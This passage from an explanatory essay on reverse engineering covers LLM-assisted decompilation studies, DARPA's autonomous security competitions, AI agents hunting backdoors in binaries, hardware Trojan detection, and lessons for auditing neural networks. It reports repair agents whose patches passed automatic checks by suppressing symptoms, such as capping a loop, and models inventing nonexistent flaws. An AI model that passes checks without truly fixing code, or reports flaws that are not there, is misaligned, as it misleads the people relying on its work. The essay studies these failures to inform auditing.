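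DeGPT-Qwen is the best evidence that the extent of the rewriting matters. It removed 16 per cent of Ghidra's placeholders, while the other refinement systems removed between 40 and 98 per cent. Its results stayed close to Ghidra's, and it preserved all the known crashes. But its output compiled slightly less often than Ghidra's, so rewriting less didn't solve the compilation problem that refinement models were meant to solve.

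An invented field, unlike a placeholder, looks the same as a correct one, so an analyst has to check every field or trust them all. Conventional decompilers also make mistakes without flagging them, as angr did when it declared signed numbers as unsigned, but on the GitHub functions they made such mistakes much less often.

### Whom the models helped

A person who works with a model may catch its mistakes. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested how such teams perform by giving 48 people two programs to reverse engineer, each compiled from a little over 400 lines of source code. Half described themselves as experts and half as novices. Everyone used IDA Pro and had a language model for only one of the two programs. The researchers scored each written explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken.

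With a model, novices scored about 98 per cent more per minute. The difference between these novices and the experts was no longer statistically significant, though a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. Experts gained almost nothing overall. They analysed standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, more than twice as fast, but spent at least three times as long on two functions with custom code. This would be expected if the models mainly recognised code similar to their training data.

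Experts with a model recorded an average of 84 names, types and comments per program, compared with 54 for those without one. But only the additions people made themselves correlated with understanding, not those that came directly from the model. The most useful habit was to ask the model to summarize a function and then rename the function by hand. Nine of the ten best performers asked all their questions about a function the first time they visited it.

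Misunderstandings appeared in 20 of the 96 explanations, split evenly between people with and without a model. But only model users described something that didn't exist. Three of them reported a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of its storage, after the model suggested one. They spent more than twice the average time on the functions where they reported it. People who more often asked the model about vulnerabilities had lower scores, although they may have asked because they were already stuck.

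### Stronger models and better checkers

Basque and colleagues ran their study in 2024 and 2025 with models such as GPT-4o, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine newer models working without human help. The three best came within one point of the ten best human performers on a seven-point version of the scale, or exceeded them:

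| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

These models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the humans. Replacing the decompiled code with the original source did not significantly change the strongest models' understanding, so on programs of this size they could already compensate for the information lost in decompilation.

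This is strong evidence against treating the older models' failures as permanent, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the scale awards points for seven correct findings and deducts none for false claims. A report that listed all seven and also described a nonexistent buffer overflow would still get full marks. The source code was also public before some of the models were trained. In 12 of the weaker models' 17 zero-scoring runs, the model made at most two useful requests to IDA Pro but still wrote a complete report.

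A stronger model also needs access to the right evidence. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, language models repaired the output of five conventional decompilers, with up to 50 attempts to make it compile. The best pairing, IDA Pro with Qwen3.5-Plus, produced code that compiled for 73.8 per cent of the binaries, but only 22.3 per cent reproduced even part of the original's printed output. That second figure ranged from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent across repair models and from 1.1 to 22.3 per cent across decompilers. A model that only repairs compiler errors can't correct a type that the decompiler got wrong if the compiler accepts it. Agents that can go back to the binary, like those in the study by Doria and colleagues, don't have this restriction.

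Better checkers have a clearer effect. When volunteers have a game's original compiler, the byte comparison rejects any rewrite that changes the compiled code, however plausible it looks. Without the compiler, an analyst can often run the binary and the recovered code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Five of the 18 methods that Kohli and colleagues classified already give the model the results of running the code, including Agent4Decompile, which did best at recovering code that compiles and behaves correctly. Running the code this way would catch the error in `decode6` as soon as an input reached the final band. This test requires code that compiles and functions that can run separately, and it can miss errors in branches that the inputs don't reach.

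Comparing behaviour cannot check the names and comments. If a model recovered the leap-year function perfectly but called it `is_valid_account`, the name would mislead anyone who relied on it, just as a wrong label on part of a neural network would. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the name with what the function does and how the rest of the program uses it.

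## Finding flaws without reading everything: autonomous security competitions

The two programs that people and models explained in those studies each came from a little over 400 lines of source code. Wireshark, a widely used tool for inspecting network traffic, has about 4.9 million lines. Reverse engineers rarely try to explain all of a program that large. They usually want to know one thing, such as whether it contains a security flaw, and try to read as little as possible to find out.

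### How people choose what to read

In 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda talked to Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. According to Nanda's notes, *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an expert makes educated guesses about what the program does and how a programmer would have written it, then looks for the few facts that would decide between them, while beginners tend to follow every variable. Yona regards turning the whole binary back into source code, which Nanda had assumed was the goal, as a massive waste of time.

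One of Yona's examples is a program that opens image files. Suppose one block of its code does a lot of floating-point multiplication (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). Decompressing an image requires this, but few other parts of a program do. If the image-handling code also calls this block, the block is very likely the decompressor, and an analyst who doesn't care about decompression can skip it.

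Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace their work on a program they had recently analysed. All of them began with an overview, and 15 listed the program's text strings and calls to outside libraries to decide where to look first. Next they scanned the promising parts for familiar patterns. One person saw the names of several well-known websites followed by attempts to connect to each, and concluded that the program was testing for an internet connection.

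In the last phase, focused experimentation, thirteen people ran the program under chosen conditions to test a specific hypothesis. One suspected that a piece of malware used an encryption method called Blowfish, so he ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros and compared the outputs. People read code line by line only when it was simple or when running it was difficult.

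*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured how much code people look at. The study recorded 33 experts and 39 novices working on two small programs, using a display that blurred every block of code except the one under the mouse. Experts dismissed about 22 per cent of the blocks after a single glance of less than two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices. The five fastest experts saw 60 to 80 per cent of the blocks before finishing, while the five slowest saw 80 to 100 per cent. Most experts didn't start with a quick survey of the whole program, but they may not have needed one, since the two programs had only 155 blocks in total.

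Volunteers who rebuild old games account for every instruction, and *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 300 successful attempts at perfect decompilation. That effort makes sense for someone who wants a working copy of the source, but someone looking for a flaw can ignore most of the program. Software can find some flaws without any explanation of how the program works.

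### Failures without explanations

*Fuzzing* starts with a few sample inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches of the code each run takes. If an input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it. A crash means the fuzzer has found a flaw. Many memory errors don't cause a crash straight away, so testers often add a *sanitizer*, a set of extra checks that stops the program as soon as it makes an error such as reading outside its own storage.

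Random changes work badly when only a very specific input causes the failure. Suppose someone added these lines to the leap-year function:

```c
if (year * 7 + 3 == 14003)
    fail();
```

Only the year 2000 triggers the failure. If a fuzzer picks 32-bit numbers at random, the probability that it misses 2000 in a billion attempts is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{32}}\right)^{10^9}\approx 0.79.$$

Recording the branches doesn't help, because 2001 takes the same branch as every other wrong year.

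*Symbolic execution* runs the program on an unknown value $x$ instead of a particular year, and collects the conditions that $x$ must meet to follow each path. At the new line, the path to the failure requires

$$7x + 3 \equiv 14003 \pmod{2^{32}}.$$

A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, returns $x = 2000$. But a program can have too many paths to check, since 40 independent yes-or-no branches produce $2^{40}$ paths, more than a trillion. Some formulas are also too hard for the solver.

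The two methods complement each other, since a fuzzer tries inputs very quickly and a solver can get past the narrow conditions where the fuzzer gets stuck. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system in which a fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines shared a pool of inputs. The pool kept a small set of inputs that together reached as many branches as possible. Each tool took inputs from the pool and added any new ones it generated. In a typical crash, the fuzzer altered recorded network traffic, a symbolic execution engine altered the result, and the fuzzer then turned that into an input that crashed the program.

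That input is a prediction about a single case, and anyone can check it by running the program. It isn't a mechanistic account, because the solver can return 2000 without any information about what the number stands for. An engineer who wants to repair the program still has to work out what went wrong.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition from 2014 to 2016 to see how far these methods could go without people. Teams built autonomous systems that had to find flaws in binaries, prove that the flaws were real and repair them, all without source code. The software was new, so the systems couldn't look up known flaws. It ran on a simplified operating system called DECREE.

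The qualifying round in June 2015 gave each system 24 hours with 131 programs, each containing at least one planted flaw. Trail of Bits' system found flaws in 65 programs but repaired 94. It could repair flaws it hadn't found because it added a check to every memory access it couldn't prove safe. If an access was invalid, the check shut the program down. The repairs broke eight of the 94 programs and left another 30 only partly working. The repaired programs were also slow, which was the main reason the system finished ninth when only seven could qualify.

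More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *CGC*, and the seven finalists met in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours. The systems attacked each other's programs while repairing their own. The scoring multiplied points for attack and defence by a measure of availability, so a repair that broke a program could lower a team's score more than leaving the flaw in place.

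Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points. Communications of the ACM reported that the systems also found flaws that the designers hadn't planted. One found a modified version of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that researchers had studied because automatic tools couldn't find it.

Mayhem then played against human teams in the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference and came last of 15. Mantovani and colleagues add that the organisers had simplified the tasks to suit the machine. This was one system in one tournament, but it suggests that a system could beat other machines and still be far from matching the best people.

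### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next competition of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. The competing systems could use language models and had the source code, so the challenge tested how well machines find flaws in code too large to read, but not how well they understand binaries.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Their systems worked without human help for 142.7 hours on 48 scored challenges, which the organisers had made from open-source projects written in C and Java. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. To score for a discovery, a system had to submit an input that triggered the flaw. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom belong to the winning team, Team Atlanta, wrote the main analysis, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*. They count 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had planted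 by hand and modelled on past ones. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the team's report on its own system, gives a total of 70, of which the system found 43.

To see how many of the same flaws existing tools could find, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, without a language model. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect inputs in a strict format, such as XML, which random changes usually break. The test favored the fuzzers in one way, because they ran only on the parts of each project that contained a flaw. But other fuzzers or longer runs might have found more.

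The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. Language models probably account for most of this advantage, because they could read the source code to work out an input's format and then write a script to produce a correctly encoded or compressed input. At least one of the seven flaws that the systems also missed required an encrypted input, and the models made too many errors over the successive steps.

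Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the systems received a recent code change and had to determine whether it had introduced a flaw. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. The organisers had therefore already narrowed the search, which is much of what a human expert does in the overview phase. Part of the imbalance may come from how the organisers distributed the harder flaws, but the result is only weak evidence that these systems could choose a target in a large project by themselves.

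The scores also depended heavily on ordinary engineering. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which may have stopped two of the systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Repairs that pass the checks

It is easy to verify that an input causes a crash, but harder to verify a repair, because the repair has to remove the cause without changing anything else. Zhang and colleagues tested two repair agents, Claude Code and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval, on the competition's flaws. They gave both agents the crashing input and the crash report. An automatic check accepted a patch if the program compiled, the input no longer triggered the flaw and the project's tests passed. Two experts then reviewed the accepted patches.

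| Agent | Passed automatic checks | Wrong on human review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some of the wrong patches stopped the symptom without fixing its cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic in place. Other patches removed the crash but changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which the tests didn't cover. Such patches are similar to the decompiled functions that passed all their supplied tests but behaved differently from the original.

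The finalists that checked their patches more carefully got fewer wrong. About 16 per cent of the winner's patches and 21 per cent of the runner-up's were wrong. Many of the more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or asked a model to criticise the patch. The two agents in the reference runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Zhang and colleagues point to a jump in ability since then, citing Claude Mythos Preview among others, so current error rates may be lower, although a better model doesn't make the automatic check any stricter.

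### Why finding flaws doesn't show that none are left

A search can miss a flaw by trying the wrong inputs, as a billion random attempts at the year-2000 example most likely would. A low estimated failure rate on random inputs also gives little assurance if an attacker can choose the input.

A search can rule out a flaw if the question is narrow enough. Votipka and colleagues observed one person who wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before anything had been written there. He checked all four paths through the relevant function. Two wrote to the memory, and the other two made the program exit before it read anything. He had ruled out the flaw without having to explain the rest of the program. Ruling out every possible memory error in a large project takes a proof rather than a search.

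The competition's results have the same limitation. *Recall* is the share of the existing flaws that a search finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flaws found}}{\text{flaws present}}.$$

The organisers know how many flaws they planted, so they can calculate what fraction of them the finalists found. They can't do this for an ordinary program, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. The finalists also found 25 real flaws in ten projects that nobody had planted, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

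Even a well-measured recall applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Plain fuzzing found 75 per cent of the flaws in C and 17 per cent of those in Java. Its overall score of 54 per cent depends on the organisers' choice to include 40 C flaws and 23 Java flaws, so a different mixture would have changed the score. The 25 unplanned flaws do not show that the systems can find unfamiliar kinds, because the rules counted only flaws that caused a recognised type of failure. One planted flaw, an integer overflow, required a different sanitizer from the usual one. Several teams included that sanitizer, but only one handled the flaw correctly.

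### Hidden backdoors in binaries

Some dangerous code never crashes, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss it. One example is a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a program, such as an undocumented message that makes a server run an attacker's commands. It doesn't cause a crash because the program is working as its author intended. Hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes hidden in chips, pose the same difficulty.

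*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark the company Quesma built to test whether AI agents can find backdoors without source code. The team inserted backdoors into open-source network programs, compiled the programs and removed the names. An agent could use Ghidra and other free tools. In most tasks, it had to decide whether the binary contained a backdoor and give the address of the function responsible. The backdoors weren't well hidden, and a skilled person could have found them fairly easily.

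The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of the backdoors. Across all models, 28 per cent of tests on clean binaries produced a false alarm. In one of these tests, Gemini 3 Pro reported a backdoor in the code that reads a server's settings and described details that don't exist in the source.

Some successful runs resembled the human method. Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It listed the outside functions the program used, noticed one that runs system commands, decompiled the code that called it, and confirmed the program could reach that code. In another server, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but assumed this was part of the server's normal work and moved on. It didn't check where the command came from, which was a message sent over the network.

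Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives the latest scores, for 26 models on 33 tasks. The highest detection rate is still 49 per cent, achieved by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also raises false alarms on 17 per cent of clean files. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, detects 46 per cent with no false alarms. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

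False alarms matter because most software is clean. Suppose a company scans 10,000 programs, one of which has a backdoor, with a tool that detects 49 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 17 per cent of clean files. The company would get about 1,700 false alarms and have roughly an even chance of catching the backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex's lack of false alarms is encouraging, but only some of the 33 tasks use clean files, far too few to distinguish a rate that low from one of several per cent.

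BinaryAudit also measures recall only for the backdoors its makers thought of, in the few programs they chose. A model could find every hidden command in these servers and still miss a deliberately weakened encryption routine.

### Is this the right model for auditing neural networks?

Nanda thought Yona's approach might carry over to neural networks, since much of his own aim was to locate the parts relevant to one task. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, he sketched a procedure in which a researcher trains a small network to imitate a behaviour of interest, works out how it does so, and then scans the real network for the same pattern. He described the evidence from such a scan as non-rigorous.

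Experts don't read all of a program's code, even though software has functions, standard libraries and decades of tools behind it. A large network has none of these advantages, so an auditor who insists on explaining every part may never finish. A targeted audit can at least answer the question someone asked, and a researcher can test a positive answer by changing the suspected part and watching what happens.

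The usual reply is that a search for known kinds of flaw misses unknown kinds. This problem is more serious for networks than for ordinary software. Any program that reads outside its own storage has an error, so a sanitizer can detect the error without information about the program's purpose. A network doesn't crash when it gives a dishonest answer, and it does the same sort of arithmetic as for an honest one. The auditor therefore has to describe the unwanted behaviour first, and the audit covers only that behaviour. Yona's shortcuts are also harder to use on networks. Programs store images and text in standard ways, but finding out how a network represents its input is hard work in itself, as Nanda notes.

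The reply refutes any claim that a network is safe because a targeted search found nothing. Searching is still worthwhile, because finding one dangerous mechanism is useful even if others remain. Reading everything wouldn't be enough either. Claude Opus 4.6 looked at the right function and dismissed it, and an auditor with a description of every part of a network could make the same mistake.

Trail of Bits' repair method treated every memory access as dangerous unless the system could prove it safe, so it didn't need to recognise each flaw. This worked because an invalid memory access has an exact definition. Nobody has defined a dangerous step inside a neural network as exactly.

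## Recovering a chip's design from its gates

Many companies design chips but have them made in another company's factory. An attacker at the factory could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit. To look for one, an analyst can take a finished chip apart, recover its netlist (the list of its gates and the connections between them), and try to work out what the circuit does.

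### From silicon to netlist

*SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, describes the usual procedure. The analyst removes the chip's package, with acid if it is plastic, and often cuts through one sample to measure each layer's thickness. They then strip the layers of another sample by etching, polishing or ion bombardment, and photograph each layer under an electron microscope. Each photograph covers only a small area, so software joins the photographs of each layer. It also lines up the layers.

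Designers build most digital chips from *standard cells*, ready-made blocks that each contain one or a few gates. Software recognises the cells by comparing parts of the chip image with reference pictures, or by using a neural network trained on labelled images. It then traces the wires and the *vias*, which connect one layer to the next.

Mistakes are common. Dust can hide cells, and uneven etching can permanently destroy part of a layer, so a perfect result requires several copies of the same chip. Networks trained on images of one chip often fail on images of another, and people still have to correct the output by hand.

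Most published work studies chips made with manufacturing processes introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover the type of transistor that followed around 2012, and none covers the type that factories began using around 2022. Private laboratories may be further ahead, but they publish little. Recovering a design is easier for an FPGA, a chip that its buyer configures after manufacture, because the analyst can decode the configuration file instead of photographing the silicon.

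### What a correct netlist leaves out

If every gate and wire in the netlist is right, software can simulate it. The analyst then has a reconstruction and can predict the chip's output for any input they try, but they still don't have a mechanistic account.

On a chip that ran the leap-year program, the test for divisibility by 4 could be a single NOR gate connected to the two lowest bits of the year. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 0. The analyst would know what this gate does, but the netlist would not show that its inputs are bits of a year.

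Design software removes the names and the boundaries between modules when it turns a design into gates. The result, often hundreds of thousands of gates or more, is called a "sea of gates". *A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (Azriel et al., 2021) divides the methods for analysing it into those based on the circuit's structure, those based on its function, and those that use machine learning.

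### Recognising an adder

Suppose an analyst finds these five gates:

```
n4 = n1 XOR n2
n5 = n4 XOR n3
n6 = n1 AND n2
n7 = n4 AND n3
n8 = n6 OR n7
```

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A structural method compares the gates and their connections with a library of known circuits and finds that this is the textbook layout of a *full adder*, which adds three bits. A functional method ignores the layout and tries all eight inputs:

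| n1 n2 n3 | n8 | n5 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

Together, `n8` and `n5` form a binary number equal to the number of ones among the inputs, so `n5` is the sum digit and `n8` is the carry. A full adder made from nine NAND gates has the same truth table, but a search for the five-gate layout would miss it.

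Chips add longer numbers by passing the carry from one full adder to the next. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs, so its truth table has

$$2^{64}\approx 1.8\times 10^{19}$$

rows. At a billion rows a second, checking them all would take about 585 years.

Analysts therefore use truth tables only for small pieces of logic. For a larger piece, they guess its function. If they guess 32-bit addition, for example, they give a constraint solver the unknown circuit and a known 32-bit adder, and the solver searches for an input on which the outputs differ. If it proves that there isn't one, it has certified, without running the circuit, that the circuit adds correctly for every possible input.

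The analyst has to make the right guess first, and also has to know which wire carries which bit. The circuit contains a clue to the order of the bits, because the lowest bit of either number can affect every digit of the sum through the carries, while the highest bit can affect only the top digit and the final carry. Some published methods skip this problem by assuming that the order is known, and others assume that somebody has already separated the module from the surrounding logic.

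### Grouping flip-flops into registers

A *flip-flop* is a one-bit memory, and a *register* is a group of flip-flops that together hold one value. A netlist shows the flip-flops but not which ones form a register.

*DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that recovers the groups of flip-flops without examining the logic. DANA removes the gates between the flip-flops and records only which flip-flop feeds which. Every flip-flop starts in its own group. Nine procedures then merge or split groups, each using one clue, such as whether two groups receive data from the same places. Flip-flops can share a group only if they have the same clock and control signals and data reaches them at the same stage.

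DANA runs these procedures in pairs to produce many competing groupings, then holds a vote. Groups that appear often usually win. When several have nearly the same number of votes, DANA picks the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight, because most data moves through wide registers. It then starts another round from the result and stops when a grouping repeats.

The table shows how closely the recovered groups matched the real registers in four of the nine designs tested, all in versions made for conventional chips. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means almost no relation. For the last column, DANA also had a list of likely register sizes, which an analyst could often get from a datasheet.

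| Design | Flip-flops | Score | Score with likely sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (cipher) | 1,976 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2,245 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| ibex (processor) | 2,354 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| OpenTitan (security chip) | 22,134 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

A result can be useful despite a low score. In DES, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into a single 120-bit register, but all 16 rounds of the cipher were still visible. A more serious problem is that someone analysing an unknown chip can't calculate a score, because they have no ground truth.

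DANA's output was enough to find the encryption hardware in OpenTitan, whose documentation mentions the AES cipher with a 256-bit key. Because the key in AES affects the data but is never affected by it, Albartus and colleagues looked for a 256-bit register that fed a 128-bit one and received nothing back from it. They found one, and the chip's specification confirmed their guess. They couldn't tell what another 256-bit register was for until they read in the specification that it held a decryption key.

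### State machines and learned labels

Some registers hold data, and others keep track of what the chip should do next. The logic that moves a chip from one step to another is a *finite state machine*. Its next state depends on its current one, so the flip-flops that store the state usually form loops. Analysts search for these loops, then use brute force or a solver to work out which states can follow which. Many methods assume that each state machine forms a small, separate loop, but Karadağ and colleagues point out that feedback in real designs often connects control and data in one very large loop.

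A *graph neural network* can learn to label the parts of a netlist from examples. Each gate starts with a few numbers describing its properties, such as its type and number of connections. The network repeatedly combines these numbers with those of the gate's neighbours, so after three rounds they summarise everything within three steps of the gate. A final layer turns the numbers into a label such as "adder" or "multiplier".

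Reported accuracies are high. One network put an average of 98.8 per cent of gates in the right type of module. Another distinguished state registers from data registers with a balanced accuracy of 96.5 per cent, a measure that gives both kinds equal weight although state registers are much rarer. But the first result comes from netlists in which the design software hadn't merged logic across module boundaries, though it often does in real products. Almost all the methods in the review also assume an error-free netlist, which photographs of a real chip rarely yield. Even at 98.8 per cent accuracy, a million-gate chip would have about 12,000 wrong labels, and the network's output wouldn't show which ones.

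### Working with HAL

HAL, an open-source program released in 2019, combines many of these methods. Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025, *HAL*) want the program to become for netlists what Ghidra is for binaries. The analyst loads a netlist and a file describing what each type of gate does, and can then explore the circuit as a graph or write scripts to analyse it.

One example is a chip with a Trojan in its encryption hardware. A HAL plug-in called HAWKEYE finds the encryption circuit and tries to identify the cipher from its substitution tables. Another plug-in, DANA, recovers the registers and draws the connections between them. In a correct design, neither the key nor the unencrypted text would have a direct path to the output register, but here both do. These connections suggest a Trojan that outputs the key when it receives a particular text. The analyst then reads the few gates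 along these paths to confirm it.

Other plug-ins help with broader analysis. One looks for circuits that add, subtract or count, and checks each candidate with a solver. Another uses the bit order in those circuits to work out the bit order of the registers connected to them. The analyst can also simulate part of the netlist, or run it on symbols instead of numbers to get a description of what it computes.

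The later steps are much less automated. Karadağ and colleagues describe how Klix and others turned a circuit into a Python program that reproduces its behaviour. But an expert still has to work out what the recovered algorithm is for, and most research stops well before that point.

### Why random tests miss Trojans

Hardware Trojans, like software backdoors, usually do nothing until a rare condition is met. If that condition is a particular 32-bit value, random tests produce it on average only once in about 4.3 billion tries.

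A machine that ran a million tests a second would need an average of 72 minutes, which is practical. But an attacker can easily choose a longer trigger. If the Trojan waits for one particular 128-bit block of text, the same machine would need about $10^{25}$ years. The trigger can also depend on a value deep inside the chip that a tester can't set directly, or on several values in a row.

### Comparing chips with a trusted design

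A designer who still has a chip's original plans and trusts them can compare the finished chip with those plans. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The red team made ten changes per chip, adding some cells and replacing others. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team couldn't alter chips that already existed, so it changed the design files instead. The blue team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

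The blue team photographed the cell layer from the back of each chip. Their software searched for added cells by looking for vias where the plans showed only filler. It searched for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the cell type specified in the plans.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
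| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of these. A person can check 517 images, and photographing each chip took one to two days, so the method is practical for someone with the right microscope.

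The three misses were all on the 28-nanometre chip, the smallest and most modern of the four, though the 28-nanometre process is more than 15 years old. Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and algorithms to help. A working Trojan would probably need several cells, so an inspection could miss one and still find the Trojan. But the study covered only changes to cells, and a Trojan made by rerouting the wires above them might not show up in these images.

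Like the byte comparison in matching decompilation, the method didn't require the blue team to know what any of the 3.4 million cells did. It can't detect a Trojan that was already in the plans.

### Looking for Trojans without a reference

A chip's buyer usually doesn't have its design, and its designer may have bought modules from a company they don't fully trust. Anyone without a trusted design to compare against has to recognise a Trojan by its form.

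*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes LoRD, a program that uses hand-written rules to locate Trojans in a netlist. LoRD targets ten types of Trojan from a 2025 contest run by the chip-design software company Cadence. One type changes two bits of a bus, a group of wires that carries one value, when certain rare values appear on another, 32-bit bus. In the netlist, its core is a NOR gate that feeds two OR gates and nothing else. LoRD searches for that pattern, traces the inputs backwards until it reaches a bus, and marks all the gates along the way.

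The contest used 60 hidden netlists, 40 of them with a Trojan. The table gives precision, the share of marked gates that belonged to the Trojan, and recall, the share of the Trojan's gates that the program marked. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect result.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean netlists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 95% |
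| Top five teams, average | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.886 | 70% |
| Trained language model | 0.204 | 0.831 | 0.254 | not tested |

The small language model, trained on the contest's 30 public netlists, marked about four harmless gates for every Trojan gate. LoRD processed all 60 netlists in less than a minute.

This is good evidence that known types of Trojan keep a recognisable form after design software has rearranged them. Nader Tehrani and colleagues wrote the rules after seeing the source code of all ten types, so the result is no evidence that the rules would detect an eleventh. Several rules also depend on wire names such as `nx[31]`, which show that a wire belongs to a bus. A netlist recovered from photographs doesn't have these names, so an analyst would have to reconstruct the buses first.

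Learned methods can do better than the language model did here, though they often give only an approximate location. Chattopadhyay, Bisariya and Sutrakar (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Identification of Hardware Trojan Locations in Gate-Level Netlist*, report that a graph neural network classified individual gates with 79.8 per cent accuracy. This rose to 93 per cent when the method also included each gate's immediate neighbours, and to 97.7 per cent when it included their neighbours too. Adding this second set of neighbours reduced the time saved in finding the Trojan from about 92 to about 50 per cent, probably because it left more gates to examine.

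### Seven results out of thirty

Accuracies like these are hard to compare and often hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues looked for the code, images and data behind the 187 papers in their review. They found 30 published sets and could obtain 25. Eighteen papers had both a tool that ran and a result to test, and the reviewers reproduced the key results of seven, or 4 per cent of all 187 papers.

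The other 11 results may still be correct. Most attempts to reproduce them failed because the netlists, images or correct answers used in the original evaluation were missing, and the reviewers didn't ask the original researchers for help. The failures include two well-known results, DANA and the network that labelled 98.8 per cent of gates correctly. Outsiders currently have to take their scores largely on trust.

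Without shared benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the field is improving. If one method scores 98 per cent on its developers' own circuits and another scores 90 per cent on different ones, the second may still be better. Albartus and colleagues noted in 2020 that the most popular test set was more than 30 years old and that none of its circuits had more than 3,500 gates or any memory. The Cadence contest is an exception, because everyone worked on the same hidden netlists. Its results showed that simple rules beat a trained model, at least for those ten types of Trojan.

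Some of the causes are specific to hardware. Chip images can reveal a company's trade secrets, export rules may apply to the tools, and the equipment costs too much for volunteers like those who decompile games. Of the papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10 per cent came with published materials, compared with 19 per cent of papers without defence or industry ties. A government agency that hires a contractor to inspect a chip may therefore have no independent way to check the contractor's report.

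### What chips and neural networks have in common

A complete netlist, like a neural network's weights, shows every connection but has no labels. Researchers who applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor also had its complete wiring, but that wasn't enough for them to understand how it worked.

The methods in this section depend on a designer having put registers, adders and state machines into the chip. DANA can group flip-flops by their clock and control signals because engineers normally connect all the bits of a register in the same way. A solver can confirm that a circuit is an adder because addition has an exact definition, and analysts could use OpenTitan's specification to determine what the 256-bit registers were for. Training may also produce parts with distinct functions in a neural network, but no engineer chose them, and no datasheet lists what they should be.

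## Program synthesis: searching for a program that behaves the same

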